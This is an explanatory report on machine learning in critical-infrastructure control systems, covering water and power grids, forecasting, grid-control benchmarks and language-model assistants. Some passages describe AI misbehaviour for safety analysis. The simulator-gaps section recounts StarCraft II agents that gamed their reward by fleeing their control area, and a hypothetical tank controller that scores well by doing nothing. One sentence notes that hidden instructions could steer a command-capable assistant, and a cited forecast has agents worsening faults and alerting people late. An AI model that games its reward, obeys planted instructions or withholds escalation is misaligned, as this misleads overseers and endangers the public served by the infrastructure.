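# AI in Industrial Control Systems: Risks to Power, Water and Other Critical Infrastructure, and the Difficulty of Protecting It Across Borders

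## What is an industrial control system, and how does it differ from office computing?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, software and operator screens that run a physical process, such as filling a reservoir or switching a power line. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. The US standards agency NIST also counts building automation and door-access systems as OT in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. Electricity, water, gas and transport depend heavily on OT. They are examples of critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously harm a society.

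Industrial control systems traditionally follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Some now contain machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from data. Attackers can also use AI as a tool against these systems, though many attacks need only a stolen password or conventional malicious software. Judging any of these risks requires knowing what the equipment normally does.

### One loop, from the tank to the operator

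A town might store its water in a tank on a hill, filled by a pump below. A sensor measures the depth of the water, and a transmitter converts the measurement into an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). University of Kentucky's *Control Equipment*, a description of the instruments in water networks, gives this range for pressure, flow and tank level. The current rises steadily with the reading, so for a tank 6 metres deep, 4 mA means empty, 12 mA means 3 metres and 20 mA means full.

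The current runs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers by fixed rules. Many water utilities use a remote terminal unit for the same job. Suppose an engineer has set the pump to start below 3 metres and stop above 5. When the level drops under 3 metres, the PLC sends a low-voltage start signal, switchgear puts 480 volts on the pump motor, and a contact signals back that the motor is running. The water rises, the sensor's current rises with it, and at 5 metres the PLC stops the pump. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the measurement that governs the next one. An open loop would run the pump on preset settings regardless of the level. The PLCs at the Watts Bar Utility District in Tennessee, which has 32 tank and pump stations, can switch between level-based and schedule-based control,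 according to *WBUD Water Project (Case Study)* (2023) by CIMON, the equipment's supplier.

The steps so far are automatic. Operators intervene through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software for monitoring and commanding equipment spread over a wide area. A server in the control centre collects readings from each station at a set interval, 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, then stores them and displays them on a screen. If the operator wants the tank fuller before a hot weekend, the server sends a new set point to the PLC. Some commands are carried out less directly. In the Kentucky description, an operator who wants 5 psi more pressure beyond a valve types in that figure, and the remote unit runs a small motor for five seconds, because the valve's setting changes by about 1 psi per second. If communication fails, the valve holds its last position. Staff can also go to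 a pump station and turn a switch from "remote" to "local", which disables the automatic controls and lets them operate the pump with two push buttons.

An operator at a desk knows the state of the tank only through this chain. If the sensor's reading is wrong, the PLC acts on it and the screen displays it, so nothing on the screen looks out of place.

SCADA suits pipelines, water networks and power lines, where the equipment is far apart. A refinery or power station has its equipment on one site and typically uses a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends set points to many local controllers.

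### The Purdue model and its weakening layers

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into layers using the Purdue model. SANS Institute's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* traces the model to Purdue University in the early 1990s and to the question of how control systems should relate to business networks. The levels below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. The right-hand column applies them to the water utility.

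| Level | What sits there | In the water utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC at the pump station |
| 2 | Supervision of one process: SCADA, operator screens | The screen showing the tank |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Years of stored levels and flows |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Billing, email, budgeting |

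The boundary between levels 3 and 4 separates the plant from the office, and for a long time it needed little protection. According to NIST, early OT was isolated from other networks and ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware. Then cheap Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless devices replaced that equipment, and companies began to connect their plants to their offices. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, lists real-time analytics, predictive maintenance and remote administration among the benefits. Small utilities wanted to save labour. Lahlou's 2002 fact sheet, *System Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)*, described a plan for one qualified operator to run several small treatment plants from a single computer. It also warned that intruders could reach systems operating over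 the internet, turn off alarms and change chemical settings.

Control systems can also connect to those of other companies, which a diagram of one company's layers does not show. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles of operational technology cyber security* gives the example of an electricity transmission company, whose OT network may connect to those of other transmission companies, generators, distributors and large customers. Some of the newer, smaller generators have control rooms abroad or permanent links to overseas vendors. The Directorate argues that the link to a 5-megawatt solar farm needs protection as well as the link to a 2-gigawatt power station, even though the power station matters more for reliability, because either link can serve as a back door.

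### Why office habits do not carry over

Office security mainly protects data, and NIST lists confidentiality and integrity as its chief concerns. In operational technology (OT), integrity and availability usually come before confidentiality, and safety comes first. Safety means that the process does not injure people or damage property, while security means protecting information and systems against misuse. The two can conflict. For example, locking a login screen after three wrong passwords makes sense in an accounts department, but in a control room it could endanger people by shutting out an operator during an emergency.

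Timing requirements are also stricter. Control loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes, and a late answer may be as bad as a wrong one. The Australian guidance raises the possibility that even a routine backup could delay time-critical safety messages if the network is nearly full.

OT components also last longer than office components. NIST puts their life at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office components. According to the Australian guidance, engineering details, such as which address in the system belongs to which circuit breaker, are likely to stay unchanged for five years and perhaps for 20 or more. An intruder who copies those details can therefore use them for years.

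Industrial control systems are harder to patch than office computers. An office laptop installs an update overnight and restarts. In a plant that runs continuously, a restart can halt production, so the owner has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, after both the vendor and the owner have tested the update. Often the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. In other cases the owner decides to leave a device with known vulnerabilities, which NCSC calls "self-established obsolescence". Some controllers also lack the memory for encryption or error logging, and some vendors' contracts forbid outside security products.

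Recovery is also slower. After an intrusion into equipment that keeps a site safe, the Australian guidance rules out paying a ransom in many cases, because nobody can quickly check whether the attacker made other changes to the files. Backups are suspect for the same reason if the intruder was already in the system when staff made them.

Processes that could kill people have a further layer of protection called a safety instrumented system. This is a separate controller that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits, regardless of what the main controls are doing. It has sensors, a logic unit, and valves or switches, and is typically used in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. In a refinery, for example, the main controller might hold a vessel at its working pressure, while the safety system closes the feed if the pressure crosses a higher threshold. The safety system needs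 to be independent because a failure in the main controls should not disable the shutdown. Designers used to ensure this by leaving the safety system unconnected to other systems. Some modern products combine the two so that the safety system can pass information to the main controls, which NIST counts as an advantage. In these products, the separation depends partly on how well the link is designed and configured.

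### Electricity: balance, frequency and the N-1 rule

Power grids must also match supply to demand at every moment, because their wires store almost no energy. In a synchronous grid, which often spans several countries, all generators turn at one shared frequency, which is 60 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; a surplus pushes it up. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, compares this to a water tank, where pumps stand for power stations and the water level for frequency.

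When a large generator fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall from 60 Hz. For the first few seconds, the remaining machines slow the fall by releasing energy from their spinning mass, an effect called inertia. Governors, which work like cruise control in a car, then raise the output of generators with spare capacity. At a typical setting, a generator would use its full capability to counter a deviation of 5 per cent, or 3 Hz, so a drop of 0.1 Hz raises its output by about a thirtieth of that capability. Governors stop the decline but do not return the frequency to 60 Hz. Software called automatic generation control does that by adjusting power stations over the next few minutes, while operators arrange reserves for the following hours. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers to protect the rest of the grid.

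In most of North America each control area steers by a number called area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections, the formula is

ACE = (actual − scheduled exchange) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

Exchange is the flow of power to neighbouring areas, with inflow counted as negative. B is the area's agreed contribution to frequency support, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. In NERC's example, an area with a B of −50 has bought 300 MW, but 310 MW are flowing in, and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. The exchange term is −10 MW and the frequency term adds 5 MW, so the ACE is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is slightly high. The actual flow and frequency come from meters, most of which SCADA reads every two to six seconds, so a false reading can change how much power stations generate.

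The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets a tight standard range for Continental Europe of 0.05 Hz either side of the nominal frequency. It also defines the N-1 rule, which requires that after the loss of any one element on a list of foreseen failures, the remaining elements stay within their limits. If two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW and nothing else can share the load, together they should carry no more than 1,000 MW, so that either could take over from the other. Operators check the rule by simulating the listed failures. A grid can be in what the regulation calls an "alert state" even when nothing is broken and every reading is within limits, because one of the listed failures would push it past those limits.

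The basic rule covers one loss at a time. The regulation has a separate term, "exceptional contingency", for several simultaneous failures with a common cause. An attack on many substations at once would fit that description, as would a fault in software they all share.

### Four kinds of model

CISA's guidance defines AI so broadly that the term covers the ordinary written logic of a PLC, including the logic that runs the tank's pump. Machine learning is a narrower term for systems that derive their behaviour from data without explicit programming. The four types that matter most here differ in what they produce.

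A forecasting model produces a number, and no equipment moves until a person or another program acts on it. According to the US Department of Energy, grid operators plan generation to meet forecast demand, then adjust it when actual demand differs. Developers build such a model from past records, such as temperature, hour, weekday and consumption. A training program adjusts the model's internal values until its predictions come close to what happened.

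An anomaly detector learns normal plant behaviour and flags readings that depart from it. One common design predicts each reading from the others and raises an alarm when the gap between prediction and measurement passes a threshold. The gap will be large if, for example, the tank level is falling while the pump is running and demand is low. The alarm does not identify the cause, which might be a burst pipe, a broken sensor or an intruder. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more faults but causes more false alarms.

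A reinforcement-learning controller produces commands. Developers train it by letting it try actions and scoring the results. They usually do this in a simulator, because early trials are close to random and too risky to run on a real water supply. For the tank, the score might fall with every unit of electricity used and fall steeply if the level left its safe band. Over many trials, the controller learns to choose actions that do well in the simulator, according to the score its developers wrote.

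A language-model agent is a large language model, a system that generates responses to written requests, with access to tools that let it take actions. An agent at a water utility might read the alarm log, look up the pump's manual and draft a repair order. With the right permissions, it could also change a set point. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same request can produce different answers. A PLC running fixed rules always gives the same output for the same inputs and stored state, and plant engineers rely on that consistency when they test one before putting it into service.

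## Where is machine learning used, and how much authority does it have?

A model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand may use the same mathematics as one that opens a circuit breaker, but their outputs are used differently. A forecasting model only supplies a number. An advisory model flags a problem or proposes an action, and a person decides what to do. A model that acts within fixed limits sends commands itself, but other equipment rejects any command outside a range that engineers have set. A model that acts alone sends commands without this check.

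A model's authority comes from how engineers connect it to other systems, so a company can increase that authority without retraining the model. It can also increase unintentionally. If a scheduling program reads a demand forecast and automatically sends instructions to power stations, the forecast changes what equipment does, even though the model's official job is only to predict demand.

| Use | Input | Output | Who or what acts on it | Usual authority |
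| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand, wind and solar forecasting | Weather, calendar, past records | Megawatts in each coming interval | Grid operators, scheduling software | Forecasts |
| Contingency screening | State of the grid, list of possible failures | Line flows after each failure | Operators, or a slower exact simulation | Advises |
| Anomaly detection | Sensor readings, market data | Alarm | Engineers or analysts | Advises |
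| Predictive maintenance | Vibration, temperature, repair history | Risk of breakdown | Maintenance planners | Advises |
| Pump scheduling | Tank levels, expected demand, power prices | Pumping times or set points | Operators, or the PLC | Advises, or acts within limits |
| Chemical dosing in water works | Cloudiness, acidity and flow of the raw water | Dose | Operators, or the dosing pump's controller | Advises, or acts within limits |
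| Cooling and distillation | Temperatures, levels, flows | Set points, valve positions | Local control system | Acts within limits |
| Grid switching by reinforcement learning | Line loadings, forecasts | Breaker and generator commands | A simulator | Acts alone, in simulation |

### Forecasts of weather, demand and batteries

Grid operators want better forecasts partly because wind power is so sensitive to wind speed. Over much of a turbine's working range, its power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a wind 10 per cent weaker than forecast yields about 27 per cent less power. The operator has to make up the shortfall from other sources. A machine-learning model can learn such nonlinear relationships from past records, along with local effects that nobody has put into a formula.

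The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for about 90 per cent of the state's electricity demand. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists dozens of possible uses across the industry, but its section on ERCOT's own current uses has only two entries. The first is a pair of forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy Texas's batteries hold, individually and in total, which matters because a 100-megawatt battery with half an hour of charge left cannot cover a two-hour evening peak. The other predicts how much electricity large flexible loads, customers that can cut their use when prices rise, will consume.

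Both tools update every hour. They forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Seven fairly simple models each make a prediction and the tool averages them, while a neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT's staff read the results in an internal web tool, which they use to analyse problems in the market. A wrong forecast can mislead an analyst, but it does not directly change any generator's output.

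### Advice on failures, alarms and repairs

Each simulation behind the N-1 rule is quick, but the number of simulations grows fast when operators consider combinations of failures. A grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 possible pairs of line failures. ERCOT says its calculation of secure power flows is slow enough to limit how many cases it studies in real time.

A surrogate is a machine learning model that stands in for the simulator and estimates the flows directly from the state of the grid and the assumed failure. The operator can then run the exact calculation on the worst cases only. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) reviews a competition to build such surrogates. According to IRT SystemX, the French research institute that announced the winners, the goal was to speed up power-flow simulation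 by several orders of magnitude so that operators could assess congestion risks in near real time. Although the surrogate only advises the operator, its ranking determines which failures are checked. If it wrongly ranks a dangerous failure as harmless, the operator never runs the exact calculation on that failure and sees no warning.

ERCOT's second entry is an anomaly detector that it was still developing in August 2025. Texas's real-time market software sets prices and generator output using data from many sources, and most pricing anomalies came from faulty input data. The existing checks follow written rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The new tool compares the inputs with the resulting prices and suggests a cause to the team that validates the market. ERCOT reports that the tool is faster than the old method in early results.

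Predictive maintenance works on a longer timescale. A model might learn from past breakdowns that a certain rise in a transformer's temperature tends to come before a failure. When it flags such a rise, a planner decides whether to send a crew. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. If the model misses a failure, the utility is no worse off than it would have been without the model, unless it has cut back its routine inspections since it began using it.

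### Closed loops in water, cooling and chemicals

A scheduling model could, for example, have limited authority over the hilltop tank, whose PLC keeps the level between 3 and 5 metres. The model could predict the evening's demand, compare electricity prices through the day, and schedule the tank to fill at night. If the PLC keeps its own rules, even the worst schedule could waste money or leave the tank near 3 metres when demand peaks, but could not make it overflow.

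Safe limits are harder to set for chemical dosing. A water treatment plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle. The right dose depends on the incoming water, and staff traditionally find it by testing several doses on samples in jars. A model can estimate it continuously from the water's cloudiness, acidity, temperature and flow. The controller can enforce a minimum and a maximum dose, but a dose inside that range can still be wrong for that day's water, so staff also need an independent measurement of the treated water.

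Google gave an AI system authority over cooling in its data centres in stages. In 2016 Google and its sister company DeepMind built a model that recommended settings for the cooling plant, and staff applied them. In 2018 they let the system send the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of different combinations of settings, and chose the most efficient one that met a list of safety constraints. The local control system checked the commands again before carrying them out, and operators could switch the AI off at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent.

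In a similar trial in early 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemicals company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run part of a distillation process at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. It adjusted valves that experienced staff had previously set by hand, keeping liquid levels steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's next owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. The controller's authority covered one part of one plant, where engineers could build a simulator for training and compare the results with years of operating data. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but they show that learned controllers have run real equipment for long periods.

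### Learning to run a power network

A transmission grid is a much harder case, because one switching action can change power flows hundreds of kilometres away. Researchers study it through a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN), in which programs operate a simulated grid. The competitions ran every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), and again in 2026. The first used a standard test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The 2026 grid has 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators, whereas real transmission networks have thousands of buses.

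The typical action is to change the grid's topology, meaning which elements connect to which. Suppose four lines meet at a substation with two busbars, the metal bars that join them. With all four on one bar, power passes freely between them. If the operator moves two lines to the other bar and separates the bars, the substation becomes two electrical points and the power has to take other routes, which may relieve an overloaded line elsewhere. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that this uses circuit breakers the grid already has, whereas paying power stations to change their output is often expensive. But the number of options makes it hard to choose, since even the 14-bus grid allows 405 switching actions, or 203 once mirror-image duplicates are removed.

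*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules. Every five simulated minutes, the controller receives the grid's topology, the flow on each line, the state of the generators, a one-hour forecast of demand and renewable output, and the time until each planned outage. The most important reading is a line's loading, which is its current divided by its limit. For example, a line carrying 950 amperes with a limit of 1,000 has a loading of 0.95.

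The controller may then switch lines, rearrange substations, change generator output, cut renewable output, or charge and discharge storage. In each of three regions, it may rearrange one substation and switch one line per step, but it cannot change that equipment again for three steps. A line disconnects if it stays above its limit for more than three steps, or immediately if it reaches twice its limit. A simulated attacker also disconnects lines without warning. Attacks in each region are scheduled about 32 hours apart on average and last about two hours each.

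**How the benchmark scores it.** A scenario lasts one week. The controller completes it if the grid is still running at the end, and fails if the simulator can no longer find a workable state, which stands for a blackout. The score for each scenario is

score = 0.8 × operation score + 0.2 × low-carbon score

Both parts of the score range from −100 to 100. The operation score falls with costs, including the cost of a blackout, and equals 0 for a controller that does nothing. The low-carbon score rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses. A controller that scored 50 on operation and 100 on low carbon would score 60 overall.

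The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered ranked in the top five. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the final test, a failure rate of about 9 per cent, with an average score of 64.39. It was also fast enough for real use, making 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest in about ten seconds.

The scenarios are deliberately harsh, so that failure rate does not mean a real grid under this controller would black out in one week out of eleven. In 764 similar scenarios that the team ran itself, the full controller completed 706, while only 152 were completed when no action was taken. But a national grid operator could not accept a failure rate anywhere near 9 per cent, and these results come from one network facing one kind of attacker.

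Part of the performance also depends on a rule that makes the simulated attacker cancel an attack if any line it could target in that region is already out of service. The team therefore deliberately kept one such line disconnected in each region. Without this tactic, attacks in the team's own runs rose from 62 to 2,378, and completed scenarios fell from 706 to 679. The team acknowledges that disconnecting healthy lines on a real grid would remove spare capacity, which an attacker could exploit.

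In 2026, Zetto and colleagues reported a higher figure, 98.43 per cent "survivability" on the 14-bus grid, for an agent modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Survivability here is the average share of time steps survived, taken at the best point of training, and does not directly measure how many scenarios the agent finished. An agent whose grid always blacked out on the last day of a four-week scenario would survive over 96 per cent of the steps without completing any scenarios.

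Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) report both measures in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. They trained a neural network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, and then trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, to imitate it. They tested each agent on the same 100 three-week scenarios on the 14-bus grid.

| Agent in Dmitruka and Freivalds | Steps survived | Scenarios completed | Scenarios failed |
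| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 26% | 3 | 97 |
| Neural network (PPO) | 64% | 37 | 63 |
| Decision tree copied from it | 78% | 59 | 41 |

The tree did better than the network it was copied from, perhaps because the network's training had not fully converged and the tree always chose the same action where the network still varied. The tree also has only 100 end points, so an engineer can read it. But in one scenario that it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line more than 20 per cent over its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds say a real deployment would need hard filters on the tree's actions and a conservative fallback, which would put it back in the category of systems that act within limits.

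Many papers report how many steps an agent survives, including *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), which tests agents on grids of up to 118 buses. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026), by Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, reports completed episodes separately. It also shows that training can be erratic, with one of its ten designs training successfully from only three of five random starting points.

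The controller that completed 189 scenarios has no learned decision rule. It generates candidate actions with conventional optimisation, simulates each for ten minutes ahead, and picks the best. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned parts in earlier versions. A model that proposed extra actions made no detectable difference, the best model for ranking actions only matched the handwritten formula, and a network that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They caution that these results apply only to the models they tried. Zetto and colleagues, whose learned agent beat its rivals, also suggest that much of the skill may lie in the search and the physics. A strong PPO agent without look-ahead still survived 91.8 per cent of steps in their comparison, so learning clearly achieves something, but the case for letting a learned model make the final decisions on a grid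 looks weak so far.

Real grids also have several operators, each in charge of one part. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, 2026) tests groups of agents that each see only some of the network, and finds that current methods struggle.

### Language-model assistants

Control rooms produce a lot of text, such as procedures, alarm logs and outage reports. ERCOT sees possible uses for language models in searching these documents, summarising SCADA data, and recommending actions in an emergency, including which customers to disconnect. It also notes that the models are probabilistic, which limits their reliability in critical work. The US laboratory NREL has named a language model for the grid eGridGPT.

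These uses differ in authority even if one product offers all of them. Finding a page in a manual is low-risk because the operator can read the page. If the operator has only two minutes to decide whether to cut off a district, the assistant's recommendation may in practice determine the decision. An assistant with permission to send commands can control equipment itself, and an attacker could then hide instructions in any text it reads.

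Engineers also use machine learning to write PLC code. They describe the task in words, such as "stop the pump if the outlet valve is closed", and a model drafts a program. Siemens, for example, sells an assistant that does this inside its engineering software. The engineers then compile the draft, test it on a simulated process and load it onto the controller. The finished program is a set of ordinary fixed rules, so no machine learning runs on the controller. But a mistake that testing misses may remain for as long as the program is in use, and a program can compile without errors even if it leaves out a condition the engineers forgot to mention.

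### How much is in service?

Grid operators themselves report fairly modest use of AI. PJM (2024), which runs the grid across all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, wrote after its own experiments that AI had enormous potential, but that this "will not be fully realized overnight". ERCOT called adoption slow in August 2025, partly because engineers cannot easily see why a model gives a particular answer. It also said that much of its data was incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and that few of its staff were ready to build such models. North American security standards limit its use of cloud computing, where other industries do most of their model training. ERCOT also warned that once a model's output guides critical decisions, data that nobody used to consider sensitive may need protection and backup.

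Vendors describe a faster shift. Cisco, which sells the networks that industrial AI needs, says in its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) that industrial AI "has reached active deployment". Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a press release about a survey that Nozomi and other companies sponsored, reports that 87.7 per cent of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, while 7.9 per cent had deployed it for more than one security function. The result depends heavily on the wording, since the first figure counts companies that only have a plan together with those that have a working system. Neither figure covers AI that controls a process. Nozomi also sells OT security products, so it has an interest in the topic looking urgent.

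## How can a machine-learning component fail with no attacker?

A machine-learning component can fail without an intruder or a broken part. Developers fit it to a set of examples, and it works as long as the plant resembles those examples. When the plant no longer resembles them, the model still produces numbers in the usual format and at the usual time, so the failure is harder to notice than a burnt-out pump.

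### Changed conditions and rare events

A machine-learning component can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. Suppose a water works trains its dosing model on five years of river samples, and a wildfire then burns the hills upstream. The next heavy rain washes ash into the river. The training data contains no samples of water like this, but the model still calculates a dose from the water's cloudiness and acidity. That dose may be wrong but still within the permitted range.

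When the difference grows gradually, engineers call it drift. CISA and its partner agencies list drift among the main risks of AI in OT, and note that a change to the production process can affect a model's performance. Equipment wear can also affect it. For example, an anomaly detector might learn that a pump delivers 100 litres per second and raise an alarm below 95. If wear reduces the pump's flow by one litre per second each year, the detector will be raising alarms during normal operation after about five years.

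Operators can correct this by retraining the detector on recent data, so that it treats 95 as normal, but they first have to find out why the readings fell. If a slowly growing leak caused part of the decline, the retrained detector will treat the leak as normal too.

Rare events can cause a model to fail even when the plant has not changed, because its training data may not include them. A storm with a 5 per cent chance of occurring each winter has a 77 per cent chance of being absent from five years of records (0.95⁵). Standard accuracy figures can hide this weakness. If one transformer in a thousand fails each year, a model that always predicts "no failure" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but is useless to a maintenance planner. CISA also says that data on the unusual cases that matter for safety are difficult to collect.

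Demand forecasts can be wrong by thousands of megawatts. Winter Storm Elliott reached the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. PJM, the grid operator for much of that region, had forecast a peak of about 127,000 MW for 23 December, but customers used about 136,000 MW. The forecast was too low by some 9,000 MW, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Few earlier days had combined such a sudden drop in temperature with a holiday weekend, so past records were a poor guide.

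Texas had a larger forecasting error in February 2021, over a longer horizon. ERCOT's extreme scenario for that winter put peak demand at 67,208 MW. During the storm, ERCOT estimated that demand would have reached 76,819 MW, about 14 per cent more, had it not cut customers off. Frozen power stations and gas equipment contributed far more to the blackouts than the forecast did. Planners had based the extreme scenario on the weather of an earlier cold winter, without using a learned model. Any method that extrapolates from the past can make this kind of error, but with a learned model, engineers may also be unable to see which past days it relies on.

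### Gaps in the simulator

A reinforcement-learning controller usually learns in a simulator, so it also learns the simulator's mistakes. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the differences between simulation and reality into four kinds: observation, action, transition and reward. All four could occur at the hilltop water tank. The simulator might supply the exact water level when the real sensor is noisy (observation), or let the pump reach full flow immediately when the real one needs half a minute (action). Its pipes might have less friction than the town's (transition). The score might count the cost of electricity but not wear on the pump, so the controller could start the pump 40 times a day, whenever the power price dips (reward).

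These gaps can make a controller perform worse in the plant than it did in training. A more serious problem is that trial and error tends to find any gap that improves the score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes an example from Jakob Foerster, whose team was training agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The rewards rose, and the team thought training was going to plan. But when they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently, and the agents collected the reward. The team fixed this by changing the boundary rules so that the built-in program could not take over.

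A simulated water tank could easily have the same flaw as the game. Suppose the simulator hands control to the PLC's fixed rules whenever the level falls below 3 metres, and the score counts only the electricity that the learned controller orders. The best policy is then to do nothing. The level falls, the PLC refills the tank, and to an engineer who looks only at the score, the controller appears to run a water supply on almost no power. The grid competition of 2026 had a similar flaw, but there the human designers of one entry exploited it, by keeping healthy lines disconnected to cancel simulated attacks.

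### Invented answers and late ones

Language models can produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. An operator might ask an assistant how long a pump must rest between starts. If the assistant fails to find the right page of the manual, it may still answer "ten minutes", which is reasonable for many pumps, even though this one needs thirty. CISA's guidance concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

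Such errors, for example in a sentence about a pump, are harder to track than forecasting errors because nothing measures them automatically. An hour after a demand forecast, staff can compare it with the meter readings and plot the errors to see whether they are growing. A link to the relevant page of the manual helps, provided the operator has time to open it.

A correct output can also arrive too late. A ten-second delay doesn't matter for the water tank, whose level takes hours to change, but a grid battery that responds to falling frequency has much less time. If it waits ten seconds for a model running in a distant data centre, the governors on other generators may already have stopped the fall, and the battery's extra power can then push the frequency too high. The model then reduces the battery's power, again ten seconds late, and these late corrections can make the frequency swing.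 CISA warns that placing AI in cloud-based SCADA may slow data transmission, and says that timing matters more when the AI takes an active part in control.

### Several models at once

Testing models one at a time doesn't show what happens when many of them respond to the same signal. If 100,000 homes have batteries that each charge at 5 kW, and software that waits for the cheapest hour, a price drop adds 500 MW of demand to the grid within minutes. That can raise the price again and cause all the batteries to stop charging, even though each home's program made a sensible choice.

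Sharing a model also removes a protection for grid operators, because the errors of different models can partly cancel. Suppose ten companies forecast demand, each with a typical error of 100 MW. If their errors are independent, the typical total error is about 316 MW (100 times the square root of ten). If all ten buy the same forecast, their errors typically add up to 1,000 MW.

Conventional equipment has already produced this kind of synchronised response. In July 2026 a power line failed near Washington, DC, and data centres in Northern Virginia each protected themselves by switching to backup supplies. Together they removed about 3.1 gigawatts of demand, roughly 3 per cent of the total, from PJM's grid in some 30 seconds. The surplus peaked at 3.49 gigawatts and took another 11 minutes to settle. Lights flickered across the region, but there was no blackout. These figures come from Сизов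 (2026), *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on TechCrunch, Reuters and PJM's data and does not mention machine learning in the switching.

Language-model agents could interact in messier ways, because they can try one repair after another. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) considers companies that let agents respond first to software faults. The agents may fix most faults, but Hochstein expects that they will eventually meet one they cannot handle, make it worse, and call a person late or not at all. That person then has to understand the original fault and everything the agents did, possibly while the agents are still making changes. This is a forecast about office-style computing, and no actual case supports it yet. The problem would probably be worse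 in a control room, because the water or electricity keeps flowing while people work out what happened.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

An anomaly detector can be very accurate by the usual measures and still produce alarms that are nearly all false. A detector might check a plant once a minute, flag 99 per cent of the minutes during an attack, and falsely alarm on 0.1 per cent of normal minutes. With 1,440 minutes in a day, it would produce about 1.4 false alarms a day. A utility with 50 such detectors would get 72 a day, or one every 20 minutes. If each took ten minutes to investigate, that would be 12 hours of work a day.

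Now suppose that one minute in a million belongs to an attack. Over a million checks, the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 attack minute | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 999,999 normal minutes | about 1,000 | about 998,999 |

Out of about 1,001 alarms, 0.99 is real, or about one in a thousand. In general, if p is the share of minutes that belong to an attack,

share of alarms that are real = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

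Reducing false alarms would do far more to raise the share of alarms that are real than catching every minute of attack, which would barely change it. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one normal minute in a million, or roughly one false alarm per detector every two years.

The result depends on the assumed rate of attack. One minute under attack in every million is equivalent to one hour-long attack every 114 years. A plant attacked more often would have a higher share of real alarms, about 9 per cent at one minute in 10,000. The calculation also treats every minute separately. Engineers can require three alarms in a row before calling anyone, which would eliminate almost all false alarms if they occurred at random. In practice they tend to cluster, because a stuck sensor looks abnormal every minute until somebody repairs it.

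Some of these false alarms are useful, since a stuck sensor needs attention even if no attacker touched it. But an operator who has dismissed several hundred alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. CISA warns that erroneous alarms can distract operators and lead to further human error, or cause a needless shutdown.

### Trusting the machine too much

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and accept a machine's output without checking it. This tendency, called automation bias, leads people either to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it or to follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

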